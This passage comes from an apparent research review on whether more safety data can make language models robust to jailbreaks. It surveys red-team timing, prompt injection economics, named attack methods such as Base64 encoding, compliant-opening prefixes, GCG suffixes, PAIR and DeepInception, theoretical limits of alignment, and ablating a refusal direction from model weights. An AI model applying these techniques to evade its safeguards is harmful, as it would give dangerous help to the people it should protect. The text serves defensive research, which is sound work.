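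These figures are minimum times, since the testers stopped before finding a universal jailbreak. A team that finds universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every 33 hours will go 100 hours without finding one about 5% of the time. The results therefore make an average much below 33 hours unlikely for testers of this kind, but they can't show whether it is 50 hours or 5,000. The much longer human tests of Constitutional Classifiers had the same limitation.

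Expert hours are also an inconsistent measure. Testers learn from earlier models and build tools that speed up their work, so the time an attack takes could stay the same even if the defence has improved. An inexperienced team could make a weak system look strong. Comparing developers is even harder, because one test may ask for biological information and another for working malware. A longer time also doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned more from its safety data, since classifiers and monitoring slow attackers down too.

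### Attacks that cost more but can be shared

The most important return from further training may be that attacks take more effort. A developer that can't stop every attack can still reduce harm by making attacks too slow for most people to bother with. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection. If the developer suspends accounts after suspicious requests, an attack that needs 1,000 attempts is much less useful than one that needs ten.

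One objection to relying on jailbreaks being harder to find is that only one person has to find each one. Suppose finding a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes five hours. Someone working alone needs thirty times as long. But if 30 people use the same jailbreak, the average is again ten minutes each, and those who copy it need almost no time.

Attackers who share a jailbreak widely make it more likely that the developer will learn of it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, recounts that a technique Amazon's researchers reported for Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic's new classifier blocks nearly all uses of that technique, but the block rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could alter the technique to get past the classifier. A public jailbreak against a hosted model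 may still not last long, whereas a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's framework for rating jailbreaks reflects both views. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that took a month to discover could still be severe if anyone can copy it from a website.

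The effort an attack requires is the better measure for casual misuse, because someone who wants a phishing email may give up or look elsewhere after a few refusals. It also suits long projects that need many separate pieces of help, such as developing a weapon, provided one jailbreak doesn't unlock all of them. Each refusal then slows the project and gives the model's developer time to notice and respond.

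An attack that still works after training matters more when a single success does lasting damage. Once a model has revealed a dangerous recipe, people can keep sharing it even after the model is fixed. Prompt injection poses a similar problem because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, which spreads out the cost of writing it. Raising that cost from $10 to $1,000 would stop some attackers, but perhaps not one who expects to steal from hundreds of accounts. Willison advises against using AI agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attempts. If those attempts were independent, they would suggest that attacks of the same kind succeed less than about 0.05% of the time, but that limit wouldn't apply to an attacker with a better method.

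## The argument that more data cannot close the gap

Some researchers doubt that any amount of safety data could stop jailbreaks. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The space of possible attacks is far larger than any training set.
2. Training protects a model mainly against attacks that resemble its training examples.
3. An attacker can search for the attacks that still work.
4. So some attack success remains, however much data the developer adds.

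The conclusion could mean that the attack success rate never reaches exactly zero, or that it has a floor above zero. The first claim is weaker, since it also holds for a power law that keeps falling towards zero as the developer adds data. The premises support only this weaker claim, because none of them limits how rare the remaining attacks can become. An argument for a floor would also have to explain why training would never reach some of those attacks.

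### Capabilities that outrun refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, give one such reason, which they call mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model acquires abilities that its safety training didn't cover. One example is reading Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. When Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoding.

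If each new ability creates new techniques for disguising a request, a developer has to add safety data just to keep a more capable model as safe as the last one. Attackers can also combine these techniques. Twenty of them make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the most successful attacks in the study were combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment (2026)* builds on this by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

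In 2023, targeted training seems to have protected Anthropic's Claude v1.3 from one kind of attack but not from others. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. A popular role-play prompt that worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 worked on none of those to Claude, but Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format. One combination of other techniques still worked on Claude 84% of the time. For each of the 32 requests, GPT-4 and Claude were each vulnerable to at least one of 28 attacks.

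These results fit the premise that safety training protects mainly against prompts similar to its examples. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they inferred what it lacked from which attacks worked. They also didn't vary the amount of data, so their claim that more data won't solve the problem is an argument from how models are trained rather than a measured result.

### Behaviours made rare but not removed

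Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a proof. They describe a language model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component P₋ before the model receives a prompt. Safety training is supposed to make α small. Prompt text much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ increases the weight of P₋, because P₋ then predicts the following text better. If α is above zero, a long enough prompt of this kind can make P₋ dominate, however small α is.

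The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The model can be written as this mixture, with α greater than zero.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However much text from P₋ the model has already read, the next sentence from P₋ favours that component by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured in log-odds.
- P₋ behaves badly on average after every possible prompt. Behaviour has a true score from −1 to +1, and the average for P₋ never rises above some negative number γ.

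Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or lower. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The developer gains little from making the bad component rarer, because the length of the guaranteed prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, based on experiments on Llama models. Going from 18 to 30 makes the bad component about 160,000 times rarer, but adds only 2.4 sentences to the guaranteed prompt if β is 5, and 0.6 if β is 20.

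The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since almost any distribution can be split in two, but the other two are much harder to satisfy. A model that has learned to stop partway through a harmful answer might have no component that stays bad after every prompt. Training could also change P₋ itself instead of just lowering its weight. The theorem would then have to be applied to a different mixture, and it might not apply at all.

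Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express an undesirable attitude and used it as a stand-in for P₋. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original model, which began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but they tested only attitudes, such as low agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model's tone might be easier to change than its refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

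The theorem also concerns whether a prompt exists, so it doesn't set a minimum success rate for any particular attack. It covers a model with fixed weights, and a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

### Many prompts, fewer answers

The size of the attack space matters only if what a model learns from one attack fails to carry over to others. The space is indeed vast, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. But the space of harmless questions is also far larger than any training set, and models routinely answer new ones.

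The model may also process many attacks in similar ways. Kang and colleagues found that prompts from supposedly different families often produced similar internal activations. Harmful answers probably vary less than the prompts that elicit them, which is why an output classifier can catch attacks disguised in ways that were not in its training data.

That advantage shrinks if the attacker can disguise the answer too. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 won't recognise a harmful answer written in it. More capable models can use subtler codes. Still, the attacker has to be able to decode the answer, and the code has to preserve the harmful details, so answers can't vary as freely as gibberish suffixes.

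### Short suffixes that protect against long ones

The premise that training protects mainly against attacks near its examples depends on what counts as near. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that training on 20-token suffixes protects surprisingly well against 120-token ones, though the two might seem far apart.

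Their theorem concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. A one-layer linear transformer receives a series of worked examples of a linear regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M further examples at the end and alters each of them by a limited amount. Adversarial training uses M_train altered examples, and the test uses M_test. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error under attack, and the part of the limit that depends on these lengths is proportional to

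(√M_test / M_train)⁴

Training on suffixes of length about √M is enough to defend against attacks of length M, so if the attack becomes four times as long, the training suffixes need to be only twice as long. The exact length also depends on an unknown constant, so the result doesn't mean that training on 10 tokens will stop a 100-token attack.

The proof assumes that the number of altered examples is at most comparable to the number of original ones, and that the attacker can change each example by an amount that grows with the square root of its dimension. It also assumes that training starts from a particular kind of initial weights and continues indefinitely, and it replaces the true training objective with a simpler upper bound. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the real error could be much lower and follow a different pattern.

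The researchers then trained five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with √M_test/M_train on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, even against suffixes of up to 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, while training with 50-token suffixes took 18 to 20 hours.

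With four other suffix attacks, the correlation was missing on some models. Fu and colleagues explain that two of these attacks hardly ever worked after training, which left little variation to measure. For the other two, they suspect that training on a single attack did not generalise well enough.

They also tried PAIR and the story-based DeepInception, neither of which uses suffixes. The table shows attack success by the length of the training suffixes.

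| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A strict version of the premise can't explain the DeepInception results, because training on gibberish eliminated an attack from a different family. This may be because the models became reluctant to write any kind of fiction. Fu and colleagues found that the general quality of the models' answers fell somewhat, but their check did not measure false refusals.

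The PAIR results fit the premise better. Even the shortest training suffixes helped a lot, but longer ones brought no consistent further gain. This looks like the limit of what training on GCG suffixes can do against PAIR, though training on PAIR's own prompts might well help more.

So protection can extend to some attacks well beyond those used in training, but not to others. It carried over to much longer suffixes here, but in Howe and colleagues' tests it didn't reliably carry over to strings at the start of the text, even in large models. In the MOOD experiments, more varied training helped with only some unfamiliar failures. Neither developers nor proponents of the argument can assume they know whether training will protect against a new attack.

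### Finding what is left

An attack is dangerous only if someone can find it. Wolf and colleagues' prompts lengthen very slowly as the bad component becomes rarer, but the work of finding them could grow much faster. If each extra sentence forced a blind search to try a thousand times as many prompts, the extra 2.4 sentences in the earlier example would multiply the work by about 16 million.

Attackers rarely search blindly. Wolf and colleagues generated their prompts easily by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which anyone can do with an open model. Someone attacking a hosted model has to use a different model as a substitute or learn from the hosted model's refusals. Experts need more hours to break guarded systems than they used to, which suggests that this can be slow, although one successful attacker can share the result.

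The defender can also use more computation while the model is answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling (2025)* reports that this makes models much more robust if training has taught them to apply security rules to unfamiliar inputs. Those experiments mostly used small models that process both images and text, so they don't show how much the extra computation would help a leading chatbot.

The premise about search is therefore true but incomplete, because it leaves out how fast the effort needed to find a successful attack rises with training. If that effort rises quickly enough, the remaining attacks may not matter much in practice, but if it rises slowly, they matter even when the attack success rate on standard tests is close to zero.

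### A longer record from image classifiers

Researchers have studied the same question in image classifiers for much longer. The usual attack changes every pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount, and robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Most of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more data than ordinary accuracy. They studied two overlapping bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points in d dimensions. In the case they studied, one example is enough to learn to tell the clouds apart with at most 1% error. If an attacker can move each coordinate by a small fixed amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning method. For a CIFAR-10 image, which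 has 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

Their experiments showed a similar gap. A classifier trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images learned its training set almost perfectly, but it classified only 47% of new attacked images correctly, compared with about 87% of new unattacked images.

The same paper proves that enough data does make models robust in the Gaussian example, although people sometimes cite its result as evidence that data can't. In its second example, which uses binary values, linear classifiers need much more data to become robust. Adding a step that rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes the need for the extra data. The design of the classifier can therefore matter as much as the amount of data.

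Zhai, Cai and colleagues later showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) that much of the extra data doesn't need labels, because a classifier can learn to keep its answer stable under attack without being given the correct label. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), however, found that more data can sometimes make adversarially trained models less accurate on ordinary inputs.

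In the first large scaling study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 classifiers and found that the best robust accuracy grew as computation to the power of 0.01. At that rate, doubling the computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 60.4%. If the rounded exponent were exact, going from 60% to 70% would require about five million times as much computation.

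Other researchers had already passed 70% with better methods and more synthetic images, so the curve mostly reflects the study's training methods. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that models scaled considerably better with synthetic data. They couldn't reproduce one published result, getting 59.9% instead of 63.6%, and they had no confidence intervals.

A few months later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported a robust accuracy of 73.71% from a model trained on 500 million images. Its fitted formula included a minimum error and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

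People also scored about 90%, largely because the attacks had made some images invalid. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images their model got wrong were invalid. Without these, the model scored 79.49% and the estimated human average was 96.46%. These figures are rough because only three people took part, all from the research team. Still, a real gap remained after the invalid images were removed. More data and computation could close it in principle, but the amount needed is infeasible.

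The gap remained in 2026. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the full set of images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". In an ordinary classifier, this set spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class span only about 10 by the same measure. Even in the most robust of the 18 classifiers they compared, the set spanned about 250, and most of the images in these sets look like noise to people. More robust classifiers had smaller sets, but this correlation doesn't prove that the size of the set causes the weakness. Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language models, where very many gibberish prompts probably lead to any given next token, but they didn't test this.

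### What carries over to text

The image experiments are in one way an easier case than jailbreaks, because the developer knows exactly which changes the attacker may make and can train on attacks that obey the same limit. Robustness still required a great deal of resources, so unfamiliar attack families can't be the only problem. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so a language model faces unfamiliar attacks as well as the difficulty of resisting familiar ones.

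In other ways, language models are easier to defend. An image classifier in these tests has to name the right class, but a language model can refuse. An attacker also has to get an answer that is actually harmful, which is harder than causing a mistake. The exact exponents and the 90% limit therefore don't transfer to language models. But it is probably still true for them that a discouraging curve may describe a particular training method and dataset, and that a better method can shift it.

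### Gaps in coverage and weaknesses in learning

More data can fail to stop an attack for two reasons. The model may never have seen anything close enough to the attack, or the way it learned to refuse may have a weakness that an attacker can exploit whatever the topic or disguise.

Mismatched generalisation is a coverage problem. Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives, a problem closer to a learned weakness. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for refusing harmful requests. An attacker can make these goals conflict by asking the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's", which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. This worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!" Wei and colleagues think the training objective causes this problem and that more data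 of the same kind therefore wouldn't remove it.

The two explanations predict different curves.

| Change in training | If the problem is a coverage gap | If the problem is a learned weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More examples of known attacks | Success of uncovered attacks stays flat | Success falls, then levels off |
| Examples of new attack families | Success drops sharply for each family added | Attacks that exploit the weakness keep working |
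| A different training target or objective, with the same number of examples | Little change | Success falls across many families |

If the failures came from coverage gaps, average attack success would fall in steps as the developer found new families of attacks. It could keep falling towards zero, but more slowly as the remaining families became harder to find. A learned weakness would keep average attack success from falling below some level above zero until the developer changed the method.

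There is evidence of both coverage gaps and learned weaknesses. A few hundred examples stopped past-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, as one would expect of a coverage gap, although they also increased false refusals. Akhondzadeh and colleagues made models more robust by changing the training target, and their models recovered more often when forced to begin with a compliant answer, which suggests a learned weakness. Most models probably have both problems, so a single curve averaged over all attacks can't be used to identify the cause.

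### Varying how refusals begin

A 2026 experiment offers more direct evidence that the form of safety data can matter independently of its amount. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Someone with access to the weights can estimate this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests.

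Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that refusal depends so heavily on one direction partly because training refusals tend to start the same way. If every target answer begins with "I'm sorry", each example pushes the model towards the same first token, and the resulting changes in its activations point in similar directions. Stable rank measures how widely such changes are spread. For the first tokens of the target answers, it is

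stable rank = 1 / (share of answers with the most common first token)

This equals 1 if all the answers start with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among 16.

To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of OLMo 2, a chat model with a billion parameters, to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions. The questions were harmless, so the model had not already learned to refuse them. The copies differed in how many different tokens could begin a refusal: 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16. Labunets stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60% of the time, then removed its refusal direction. In copies with more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing the direction prevented fewer refusals.

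The number of distinct training questions stayed the same, so a larger dataset can't explain the difference, though the copies needed different numbers of training steps, which might have contributed. Labunets tested only one small model and one attack, which requires access to the weights, and did not try removing several directions at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show that varied refusals would stop an ordinary jailbreak, and Labunets doubts that they would be a complete defence. But a developer who had only added more refusals beginning with "I'm sorry" might have seen robustness to this attack level off, and wrongly concluded that no safety data could improve it further.
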